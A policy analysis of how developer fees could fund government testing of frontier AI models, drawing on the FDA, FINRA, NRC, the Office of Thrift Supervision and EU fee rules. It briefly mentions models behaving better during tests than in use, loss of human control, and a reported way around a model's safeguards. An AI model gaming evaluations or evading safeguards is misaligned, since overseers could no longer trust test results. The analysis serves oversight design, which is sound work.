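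Taxpayers would still pay for some testing under Thomas's plan. The government supervisor could keep a registry of approved open-weight models, which anyone can download, and test them at public expense. If a model failed, a company that wanted to submit a corrected version would pay for the second test.

### Objections to industry money

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think a body modeled on FINRA could work, but they object to funding it entirely with industry money. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. They compare full industry funding to credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute in September 2026, former Treasury official Graham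 Steele also drew on financial crises to criticize the self-regulatory model.

The comparison to credit-rating agencies fits developers paying testers directly better than it fits a self-regulatory organization like FINRA. A bond issuer that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient. An AI developer would have to belong to the only self-regulatory organization, so it couldn't switch to another tester if it disliked a result.

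Industry money could still affect the rules the tester applies. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore divide the work into three parts and fund them separately. One group would define what "safe" and "tested" mean and would take "no dollar generated by an AI company". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, possibly through an engineering organization such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing an organization such as RAND, which has experience with classified research, with one that specializes in civil rights.

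This would address a weakness of PDUFA, under which the companies that pay the fees also help negotiate the FDA's performance goals. But the line between standards and tools isn't very clear, because evaluators can only measure what their tools allow. If developers paid for excellent software to test hacking and neglected tests of deception, they would influence what evaluators looked for without changing the written standards. The plan also needs a reliable, neutral source of money for the standards, which Nguyen and colleagues don't identify.

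They would also have each developer sign a single agreement to provide funding for several years and give evaluators access to its models, including unreleased ones. The developer then couldn't quietly withdraw one while continuing the other. AISI's 17-day loss of access in September shows why this could be useful, although an agreement between a developer and an evaluator might not hold if the White House asked to suspend it.

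Even a well-designed American body might have trouble persuading people in other countries to accept its results. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be wary of an organization that American AI companies pay for. Their proposal would reserve seats for those governments and for public interest groups.

Thomas addresses the concern about capture mainly through the board's design. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and developers would jointly elect the industry governors instead of each appointing one. The government supervisor could write a rule itself if the organization failed to produce an adequate one. Thomas also expects developers to support enforcement against their competitors, because a rule may cost one company much more than another.

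That last argument works only where the companies' interests differ, and all of them might prefer a small budget or a generous definition of acceptable risk. Thomas's rule for choosing independent governors could also weaken the board. After the first group, each candidate would need majority support from both the independent governors and the industry governors. Thomas wants this rule so that the industry will respect the people chosen, but it would let the industry reject anyone it considered too strict. The independent governors would hold a majority on the board, but eventually all of them would be people the industry had approved.

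Gadinis offers a different way to protect the people who write standards from those who fund them. An international accounting standards body began in 1973 as what he calls a club of the profession, and the SEC refused to recognize its rules until it changed. In 2001, its board became separate from the industry that funded it. Members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they didn't control. From 2009, a group of securities regulators could veto board appointments but had no other power over the board. Industry money could therefore pay for standards without going directly to the people who wrote them. But the foundation would still have to keep its donors unless the law required them to pay.

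Congress could also avoid self-regulation by letting a government agency collect industry fees and pay high salaries. Thomas accepts that this is possible in theory but considers it unrealistic because Congress doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million. He is probably right about the salaries. Funding is a smaller obstacle, since Congress has let the FDA, an ordinary government agency, collect large industry fees for more than 30 years.

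### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

In September, President Trump cast doubt on the idea of a new AI agency. In a post that Gadinis quotes, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Members of Congress from both parties had been discussing stronger oversight. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, wanted an office that could block a model's release, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause in AI development until a new cabinet agency was ready.

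On September 29, the White House announced an agreement with the industry instead. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The companies' commitments included the independent audits described earlier, which the government can't enforce.

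Days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the group would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The FINRA idea may therefore have a supporter on the task force in Bessent, and Clayton knows FINRA's model well because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

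But the task force was concentrating on ways to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). That makes a compulsory fee less likely in the near term, because a self-regulatory organization with binding rules and mandatory membership would need new legislation. Thomas thinks the president could first sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government special powers over industry. Developers could fund such a body, but they could also stop funding it.

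Outside groups were still publishing alternatives in the autumn. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described one such framework, from Americans for Responsible Innovation. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. New York's assessments will have taken effect by then.

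Britain is further from a fee, even though it has the larger testing body. Ministers have resisted making AISI's tests mandatory. A law requiring the tests would give a fee an obvious legal basis, because it would already specify which companies and models it covered. Parliament could instead charge developers a fee while leaving the tests voluntary, but it would still need to pass a law defining who had to pay. Until then, AISI could accept only voluntary contributions from developers, who might stop paying after an unwelcome finding.

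## How far does the drug evidence carry over to AI models?

People have been proposing an "FDA for AI" for about a decade. Andrew Tutt suggested one for algorithms in 2016. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked senators for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for powerful models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew lessons from the FDA for general-purpose models. Critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson replied that licensing would cause technological stagnation. Most of this debate is about the power to approve products, and fees come up only in passing.

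For *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute asked a group of experts on drugs and AI whether AI needs an FDA. Many answered "No, at least not in that exact form." Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of FDA deadlines described earlier, wrote *An FDA for AI?* (2024) with Ezell. They set out the conditions that make drug regulation workable and doubt that frontier AI meets them yet. PDUFA was added to a system that already met these conditions, so the more of them AI lacks, the weaker the drug evidence is as a guide to what developer fees would do.

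### The power to refuse approval

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The power to require tests and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. A drug company runs the trials the FDA wants because it can't sell the drug otherwise. It usually has other drugs in development, so it also wants the agency to think well of it. The AI Now Institute calls this control over market entry the FDA's "big stick" and finds nothing comparable for AI.

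CAISI and AISI have no such control, because developers take part in their testing voluntarily.

This makes fees less attractive to the companies that would pay them. Drug companies accepted PDUFA because they needed the FDA's decision and wanted it sooner. A developer that can release a model whenever it likes gains little from faster testing. Congress had also required drug companies to show that their products were safe since 1938, 54 years before it introduced the fees. An AI fee adopted now would come before any such requirement, so lawmakers would probably have to impose the fee rather than negotiate it. A tester without a veto does benefit the public in one way, because companies have less to gain by influencing it. They would still have some reason to try, since a bad public finding can drive away a developer's customers.

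The government can sometimes stop a model by other means, as it did with the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other models on the market carried the same risk. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks later. Developers might willingly pay for testing that made such orders rarer, but only if a good result limited what the department could do afterwards.

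### Who runs the experiments

A drug company runs its own trials and sends the FDA the data. Carpenter and Ezell note that these experiments, rather than the agency's decision, account for most of the cost of drug regulation. CAISI and AISI, by contrast, run experiments themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both bodies access to its systems at various stages of development for ongoing tests.

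This difference strengthens the case for fees, because an extra AI evaluator produces new evidence that the developer had no chance to select, while an extra FDA reviewer looks more closely at evidence the company supplied. But it also makes deadlines riskier. If a drug reviewer rushes, a colleague can go back to the complete trial results later, but a rushed AI evaluator runs fewer experiments, which leaves less evidence to recheck.

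AI testers also need a lot of computing power, which the AI Now Institute sees as a source of conflicts of interest. The main American suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell their own AI products. If CAISI rented processors from Google, Google would get part of its fee back as revenue, and the center would rely on equipment from a company it was testing. Government-owned computers would avoid this problem.

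### Products that change after release

A drug's formula stays the same after approval, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took the drug. AI developers, however, keep changing their models. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training can change what a model does, and so can the software other companies build around it. A finding about one version may therefore not hold for the next.

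A fee for each new model would therefore be easy to avoid. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, would set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Suppose a developer had to resubmit a model whenever a single update raised its score on a hacking test by 10%. It could release five updates that each raised the score by 8%, for a total gain of 47%, and never pay for a second test. A threshold that measured the change since the last evaluation would close this gap. A yearly fee would be simpler, because the developer would owe the same amount however it labeled its releases.

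Release may also be the wrong stage to focus on. A drug kept off the market after failing its trials harms nobody, but an unreleased model can still do harm, because it can be stolen and its developer can use it internally for months.

The FDA's record is poor after a drug is approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies and had fulfilled 26 of those commitments five years later. Companies have less reason to cooperate once a product is on sale, even when the regulator can withdraw it. A fee program for AI would need to set aside money from the start for testing released models, whereas PDUFA paid for little safety monitoring in its first decade.

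### A small number of developers

The FDA handled the equivalent of 119 full drug applications in 2025. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which analyzes OpenAI's proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. Khan argues that with so few, the government could test every model itself, which might be quicker and more independent than licensing private assessors. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in industries with few firms, because the regulator can keep track of them all.

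A small industry therefore makes government testing more practical, but each company pays a large share of the cost. It also makes performance goals less flexible. The FDA's target of finishing 90% of reviews on time lets it run late on a dozen difficult drugs out of 120. A body that evaluated eight models a year would miss a 90% target if it finished even one late, so it would have no room to take longer over the most worrying model, which most needs the time.

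### Tests that are still being developed

Drug regulators know fairly well what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have established ways to measure the damage and estimate how likely it is. Before a trial, the company and the FDA agree on the outcome that will count as success. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of anything similar for catastrophic AI risks may be the greatest obstacle to an FDA-style system. AI testers mostly check for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Similarly, regulators' stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

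Testing has advanced since 2024, but Khan found no accepted way to measure two of the main risks in OpenAI's proposal: loss of human control, and AI systems that speed up their own development.

This strengthens the case for some kind of public money, since better methods would help every developer and none has much reason to pay for them alone, but it weakens the case for negotiated fees. The FDA already had a long-established standard of proof when drug companies bargained with it over speed in 1992, while AI developers would be bargaining as officials were still writing the standard. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of its methods with the developers, and Khan warns that whoever defines a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous.

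Secret standards, like those in the White House's testing framework, would make this worse, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a fee-funded tester that met its deadlines had become faster or had done less testing.

### What a deadline would buy

Drug companies have good reason to pay for enough reviewers, because a late review keeps their products off the market. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for AI testing, and a delay in testing has very different consequences under each plan.

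OpenAI proposes requiring the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, once the center has the staff and equipment. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and could recommend changes, but it couldn't block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. A law would set a time limit, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

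OpenAI's plan relies on appropriations and doesn't mention a fee. Suppose Congress added one, along with a goal that CAISI complete 90% of evaluations within a 30-day limit. The fee would give the public more completed evaluations, but it wouldn't get a developer's model released sooner, because the developer could release it on day 31 whether or not CAISI had finished. Drug companies benefit under PDUFA when the FDA has enough reviewers, whereas an AI developer that expected an embarrassing result would be better off if CAISI stayed short of staff.

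Khan makes the related criticism that the evaluation would be least binding when CAISI was busiest, because developers could go ahead automatically if the center ran late. Khan suggests giving the center a limited extension instead. More money would also help, and a draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's reported budget. However, Khan expects specialist staff and classified computing facilities to remain hard to get.

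Another part of OpenAI's plan could give developers a reason to want the evaluation finished. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that haven't been through a recognized evaluation. The plan doesn't specify whether this ban would cover models released because CAISI ran out of time. If it did, developers with government customers would lose business until CAISI finished evaluating their models.

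Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published eight days after OpenAI's plan, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. At least every six months, each developer would publish a report on the risks from its models, and an independent evaluator would examine the models and publish a review of the report. The evaluators would be private at first, although Anthropic would like a government agency to be able to do the job eventually.

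The framework also offers lawmakers several ways to stop dangerous models. An agency could fine a developer, ban it from deploying further models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Violations could include cases where the evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access". To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. In an essay released with the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the government's early steps were at least a year behind AI's progress. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

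Anthropic's plan sets no deadline for evaluating each model, so a PDUFA-style goal would have to apply to the six-monthly reviews. Developers would then have a reason to support fees that fund the reviews adequately, because the agency could block a developer's next model if an evaluator had too few people to do a proper review.

| Arrangement | If the tester needs more time | Who bears the cost of delay |
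|---|---|---|
| FDA under PDUFA | The drug stays off the market | The company, and patients who would benefit |
| OpenAI | The developer may release the model | The public, which goes without a finished evaluation |
| Khan's alternative | The tester gets a limited extension | The developer, for a short time |
| Anthropic | Too little time for the evaluator counts as a violation | The developer, which risks a fine or a ban on new models |

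Anthropic's plan gives developers the better incentive, but a performance goal could undermine it. If a government agency both carried out the reviews and judged whether each had taken long enough, a promise to finish 90% of them on time would tempt it to accept rushed reviews. A court or a separate office would be a better judge.

Any deadline also needs a fair starting point, so an AI tester would need something like the FDA's 60-day check that an application is complete. Otherwise, a developer could use up most of a 30-day limit by providing slow or unreliable access, or by replacing the model halfway through.

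### How a tester might save time

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI couldn't send a model back as the FDA can with a drug application, so it would have to save time on the tests themselves.

The easiest way would be to run each test fewer times. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. If evaluators run 100 attempts, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. If they run 25, the chance falls to 40%. Either way, they could honestly report that they had completed the test, and a reader who saw only the conclusion wouldn't know that the shorter test was much more likely to miss the danger.

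Other shortcuts are just as hard to notice. Evaluators could spend less time looking for the prompts and software tools that bring out a model's full ability. They could stop an AI agent after two hours when it might have succeeded after ten. They could also rely on the developer's own results for biological risks instead of running a study with human volunteers, which takes time to organize no matter how many staff they have.

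Performance goals could discourage this if they covered the amount of testing as well as its speed. Before each evaluation, the tester could file a plan listing the tests, the number of attempts at each and the hours reserved for preparation. The goal would be to complete 90% of the planned work, and the tester would have to explain what it left out. It could report these figures to the public. The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA has to account to companies for how it spends their fees and whether it meets its deadlines, and that it holds far more meetings with them than with the public.

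### How to detect a deadline effect

The research on drug deadlines suggests comparing models whose evaluations ended in the last few days before the deadline with models whose evaluations ended earlier. Researchers could count the serious problems that came to light in each group over the following year, such as a way around the safeguards or a dangerous ability that the evaluators had missed. Models released with unfinished evaluations should be included in the deadline group, because leaving them out would hide the worst cases.

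This comparison would have the same weakness as the drug studies, since difficult models take longer to evaluate and may cause more trouble anyway. Popular models would also attract more outside testers, who would find more flaws in them.

The bigger problem is that there are too few models to study. Suppose 20% of models evaluated early later turn out to have a serious problem, compared with 40% of those evaluated near the deadline. Researchers would need about 80 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference. If five developers each released three models per year, reaching 160 models would take almost 11 years. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that society might not recover easily from the most severe AI risks, so it is dangerous to learn by waiting for harm to appear.

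Researchers could learn faster by comparing tests instead of models. For each model, the tester would randomly choose which tests to run in the final week before the deadline. After release, a second team would repeat all the tests on the same version without a time limit. If the final-week tests had missed more dangerous abilities than the earlier ones, the deadline would be the likely cause, because the model was the same and the timing was random.

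With 15 models and 40 tests for each, this would produce 600 comparisons a year. They would be less informative than results from 600 separate models, because one unusual model could affect 40 of them. Still, they could reveal a large effect within a year or two. The developer would have to keep the tested version available after release, including any copy with weakened safeguards. A fee law could require this and pay for the second team.

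## How would a fee be set when only a handful of developers would pay?

A fee law has to specify how much money to raise and how to divide that amount among developers. The FDA's formula spreads its fees over so many drugs that one company's withdrawal would have little effect. With about five frontier developers, the choice of formula can shift tens of millions of dollars a year from one company to another, and a single departure can cause a budget shortfall.

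### A $100 million bill and five developers

In a hypothetical example, a testing body costs $100 million a year, about what the draft House bill implied for CAISI, and five developers with combined revenue of $125 billion pay for it. The table compares a flat fee with a pro rata fee based on revenue, and the last column shows the pro rata fees if the largest developer leaves.

| Developer's revenue | Flat fee | Flat fee as share of revenue | Pro rata fee | Pro rata fee without the largest |
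|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $20 million | 0.03% | $48 million | – |
| $40 billion | $20 million | 0.05% | $32 million | $61.5 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | 0.1% | $16 million | $30.8 million |
| $4 billion | $20 million | 0.5% | $3.2 million | $6.2 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million | 2% | $0.8 million | $1.5 million |

The flat fee matches the cost of testing more closely, since a model from a small company takes about as long to test as one from a large company. But the flat fee is 2% of the smallest developer's revenue, which could be more than its profit. The pro rata fee charges every developer 0.08% of revenue and leaves the testing body dependent on one company for 48% of its money. If that company left, the rate for the others would rise to 0.154%. Under the flat fee, the same departure would raise each remaining bill from $20 million to $25 million.

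A legislature might try to combine the advantages of both by using the pro rata fee but capping each company's share at 25% of the budget. The three largest developers would then pay $25 million each. The other two would together pay the remaining $25 million, which is 0.5% of their revenue and more than six times the ordinary pro rata rate. With so few payers, any rule that reduces dependence on the largest company moves much of the cost to the smallest, unless taxpayers make up the difference.

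The flat fee also gives developers a strong reason to stay below the threshold at which the law applies. Suppose the threshold is $500 million in revenue and a sixth developer is about to cross it. It would owe a flat fee of $16.7 million, so it would do better to turn away its last few million dollars of sales. Under a pro rata fee, it would owe about $400,000. ICLE, a think tank that applies economics to law, describes similar "compliance cliffs" in American banking, where banks come under new rules when they pass $10 billion in assets. A fee law could remove the cliff by charging only for revenue above $500 million.

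### Charging for tests or for hours

Charging for each test can drive the price up, although it looks fairer because companies pay for what they use. If the five developers submit a total of 15 models a year, the body has to charge $6.7 million per model to raise $100 million. If each developer then submits one model fewer, the price rises to $10 million, which gives them a reason to submit even fewer.

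Billing by the hour at least matches the charge to the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has long experience of this. By law it must recover about 100% of its budget from the companies it regulates, after certain exclusions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out the calculation behind its two hourly rates. Most applicants pay the standard rate, and developers of advanced reactors pay a reduced one for certain work:

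| Step in the 2026 calculation | Standard rate | Reduced rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits of staff who do the work | $361.3 million | $282.8 million |
| Program support | $115.3 million | Left out |
| Agency overhead | $312.3 million | Left out |
| Full-time posts | 1,582.1 | 1,236.6 |
| Working hours per post | 1,481 | 1,481 |
| **Hourly rate** | **$337** | **$154** |

The reduced rate covers only the staff in the reactor safety program. At the standard rate, more than half of what a company pays goes to support and overhead. The standard rate rose from $318 in 2025, mainly because the agency lost the equivalent of about 121 full-time direct staff, many of them to a resignation program, and had to spread its overhead over fewer hours. If an AI testing body lost evaluators to developers, its hourly rate would likewise rise as it became less able to do the work.

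Hourly billing rewards a company for preparing well, because a clear application takes less time to review. In AI testing, a developer that provided stable access and good documentation would save money. But hourly billing also means charging for early technical discussions. A company considering a new reactor can have a free introductory meeting with Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, but the agency starts billing once the discussion becomes technical. AI testers would want technical discussions early, while a developer can still change its model.

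The hours needed also depend on what testers find. If a model did unexpectedly well at hacking, they might want another 400 hours to learn the extent of its ability. At the NRC's standard rate, that would cost $134,800, a very small amount for a company with billions in revenue. A developer would have more reason to object to the delay or the likely findings than to the bill, so the testers would need the authority to decide how long to continue.

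Nuclear companies have complained more about not knowing what a review will cost. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and to enforce them with fixed caps on fees. The caps took effect in August 2026 and cover reviews that end in a final safety evaluation. In its announcement, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*, the NRC emphasizes that applicants will know their maximum bill in advance. In AI testing, the models that cost more to test than such a cap allowed would tend to be those with the most worrying results, so a cap would be safe only if the testing body had other money to finish those tests.

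For simpler applications, the NRC charges a flat fee based on the average hours that similar applications took over five years. An AI tester could eventually do the same, but a five-year average would be of little use for models that change every few months.

The NRC gets most of its fee income from annual fees. In 2026 it expected to collect $630.6 million in annual fees and $188.2 million in hourly fees for services, so hourly fees would make up 23% of the total. The FDA's drug program gets a similar share, a fifth, from application fees.

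The NRC's annual fee makes up for changes in its income from hourly service fees, so existing plants pay more when applicants need fewer hours of staff time. The agency expected service fees from power reactors to fall from $174.1 million in 2025 to $158.6 million in 2026, partly because staff had found quicker ways to review license renewals and had finished reviewing a new design from the company NuScale. This drop was one of the main reasons the annual fee for each reactor rose from $5.32 million to $5.55 million.

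This works because 95 reactors share the cost. When the Palisades plant in Michigan rejoined the group after a shutdown, the fee for the others fell slightly. If one reactor closed, the rest would pay about 1% more.

### Revenue, computing power or spending

A legislature that divides a yearly charge by size has to choose a measure of size. Revenue is the easiest to check because companies already report it in audited accounts. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, charges online services a fee in proportion to the worldwide revenue of the parts of their business that online safety law covers. Services with less than £250 million a year are exempt.

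The difficulty is deciding which revenue to count. Some frontier developers sell little except AI, while others put their models into search engines, advertising and office software and never charge for them separately. If the fee covered only AI revenue, a large group could lower its bill by giving the model away with another product. If it covered all the group's revenue, the measure New York's RAISE Act uses to define large companies, online shoppers and advertisers would indirectly help pay for AI testing. Counting all revenue would make the fee harder to avoid, but the largest technology groups would pay a larger share of the total.

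A fee based on revenue would also miss a company that trains a powerful model before it has anything to sell. The company would owe nothing, even though testing its model costs as much as testing any other.

A fee based on training compute would apply to that company, and compute is a better guide to how capable a model is likely to be. But the fee would also reward developers for using less compute in training. Suppose a developer could train a model with 4 × 10^26 operations, or train a smaller one with 10^26 and let it work longer on each problem. The smaller model might do just as well on dangerous tasks, but its developer would pay a quarter as much. The fee would also depend on a figure that developers usually treat as confidential and outsiders can't easily check. Thomas's proposed levy on compute providers avoids part of this problem, because cloud companies' bills record what customers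 bought.

A third possibility is to base the fee on AI spending, which the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework use as a threshold. This would also reach developers without revenue. But it would give developers a reason to label AI costs as something else, and it would charge them for their own safety research. Lawmakers could exempt that research, but then developers would want to classify as much work as possible as safety. A study of how models deceive people, for example, could plausibly count as safety research or as work on making models more capable.

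Small differences in the measure matter less when the rate is low. At 0.08%, a developer that hid $1 billion of revenue would save $800,000, which might not be worth the legal risk. Most of the problems with a poor measure would come from lawsuits and from companies near a threshold.

### What happened at the Office of Thrift Supervision

ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommends that Congress consider how a fee might affect both the agency's decisions and the payers' behavior. The supervision of savings banks before the 2008 financial crisis is a well-known warning about the effect on agency decisions.

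The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw savings banks, or thrifts, and depended on their fees. Its largest payer was Washington Mutual, a bank with $300 billion in assets, whose fees made up 12–15% of the OTS budget (Levin, 2010, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*). The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* puts the bank's fees at $30 million or more a year.

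OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, including poor checks on borrowers and billions of dollars in risky mortgages. Each year the bank promised to improve, and OTS accepted the promise. In a 2007 email to staff about a lunch meeting with the bank's chief executive, OTS director John Reich called him "my largest constituent." OTS took its first formal enforcement action on September 7, 2008, 18 days before regulators closed the bank.

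OTS also sided with Washington Mutual against other regulators. In 2006 the banking agencies were preparing stricter guidance on risky mortgages, which the bank calculated would cut its lending by 33%. OTS used the bank's data to argue against strong limits, and later gave thrifts extra time to comply. It refused to let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured the bank's deposits, join an examination. The FDIC spent more than a month urging OTS to lower the bank's safety rating, then lowered it alone.

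The fees may not have caused all this, and Levin offered them only as a possible part of the explanation. Another part is that the bank wasn't losing money, which the examiner in charge said in a 2005 email made it hard to do more than nag. IndyMac, a smaller thrift under OTS, also made risky loans and collapsed in the same summer. *The Second S&L Scandal* (Hudson and Overton, 2009) blames weak OTS oversight for both failures. If OTS was just as lenient with a smaller payer, its leniency can't have come only from the size of Washington Mutual's bill.

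Reich defended OTS's record by telling senators that WaMu collapsed because depositors rushed to withdraw their money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. The run may explain why the bank failed that week, but not why OTS left known problems uncorrected for years.

A thrift could also switch supervisors, because American banks choose among several kinds of charter, each with its own supervisor. The old supervisor then loses that bank's fees. American Banker's opinion article *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest* makes the same complaint about the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which gets more than 95% of its revenue from fees paid by banks that chose national charters. HousingWire's *Senate subcommittee recommends complete dismantling OTS* reported that after the crisis, Congress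 had the OCC absorb the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). That left banks with one fewer supervisor to choose from, but it didn't end fee funding.

Supervisors can be lenient for reasons unrelated to fees. *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* summarizes a study of banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining. The state supervisors were more lenient, and the banks they treated most leniently were more likely to get into severe trouble later. The researchers traced the difference to the states' greater concern for the local economy and their smaller staffs and budgets. They found no support for the idea that corruption, including the hope of a job in banking, was a cause. A government that regards its leading AI companies as national assets might be lenient with them no matter who pays the testers, and an underfunded testing body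 might be lenient because it lacks the resources to be strict.

In the hypothetical example, the largest developer supplies 48% of the budget, more than three times Washington Mutual's share. It would have fewer alternatives, because there would be only one national testing body. But it could still try to avoid the fee by moving its AI business into a separate company below the threshold, or by training its models abroad. A law could prevent both by counting affiliated companies together and by charging any developer that offers a covered model in the country, wherever it trained the model.

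The law can also determine who loses money when a large payer leaves. OTS lost income when a thrift switched to another supervisor, so its staff had reason to worry about departures. If the law fixed the testing body's budget and divided it among whoever remained, the other four developers would have to cover the missing $48 million. They would have a strong reason to oppose any special treatment for their largest competitor. The testers would have less reason to fear losing a large payer, as long as the law allowed the higher rate and the remaining developers could afford it.

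### Europe's formula and its cap

The closest existing model for charging a few technology companies comes from the European Union. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and charges each a yearly fee to cover the cost. The Commission added ChatGPT on August 31, 2026, and Schumacher (2026) reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that it is the first AI chatbot to come under the regime. ChatGPT joined as a search engine, and two other services added with it brought the total to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). OpenAI's fee would pay for supervision of matters such as illegal content and harm to minors, but not tests of weapons-related abilities.

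The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) explains the method. The Commission first estimates what supervision will cost in the following year. It then divides that cost among the services by their number of users and by how many days of the year the rules applied to them. In simplified form:

fee = total cost × (service's users × days covered) ÷ (the same product added up for all services)

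No provider has to pay more than 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit from the year before. When a provider reaches that cap, the Commission moves the rest of its bill to the providers still below theirs, and repeats this until it has allocated the whole cost. For example, a service with a tenth of all users would owe €6 million of a €60 million total. If its owner made a profit of €4 billion, the cap would be €2 million, and the other providers would share the remaining €4 million.

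A company that makes a loss has a cap of zero and pays nothing. Meta complained that this lets firms with many users escape the fee and leaves others to pay more, according to PYMNTS's *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (2025). The Commission uses profit on the grounds that it reflects what a company can afford.

The same cap would fail in the AI example. Suppose the two largest developers made profits of $15 billion and $10 billion and the other three lost money while they expanded. The testing body could collect at most $7.5 million and $5 million, an eighth of the $100 million it needs. To pay the full amount at 0.05% of profit, the developers would need combined profits of at least $200 billion. The European fee works because some of the world's most profitable companies pay it, and because the total is modest, at €54.8 million in 2025.

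A cap of 0.05% of revenue would raise more, but still at most $62.5 million from the five developers' combined revenue of $125 billion. That is $37.5 million short of the $100 million budget. Moving the shortfall to other developers wouldn't help under a pro rata fee, because all five would reach the cap together. Starting from a flat fee wouldn't help either, because the five together still couldn't pay more than 0.05% of their combined revenue.

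The cap therefore has to be high enough to fund the budget. In this example, it would need to be at least 0.08% of revenue to cover the full cost, and at least 0.154% to keep covering it without taxpayers' help if the largest payer stopped paying. The higher cap would still protect the smallest developer, which would never pay more than about $1.5 million.

### What the companies challenged in court

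Meta and TikTok sued over how the Commission had counted users for their first bills, which covered 2023. The platforms report their own figures, but they use different methods and some keep the details confidential. The Commission instead applied one method to all of them, using estimates from two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the reported figures.

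In September 2025, the General Court of the European Union annulled both bills. Its reasoning in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) was narrow. The court accepted that the Commission could use a common method, since what matters is each service's size relative to the others. But the Commission had set out the method in an annex to each company's bill, while the law required it to put the details of the calculation in a general regulation, to which the European Parliament and the member states could object before it took effect.

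The court didn't order refunds. It had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and it reasoned that repaying Meta, TikTok and any others with similar claims could leave the Commission without the means to supervise them. According to *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on both rulings, the old bills stay in force while the Commission corrects the method, which it must do within 12 months after the judgments become final.

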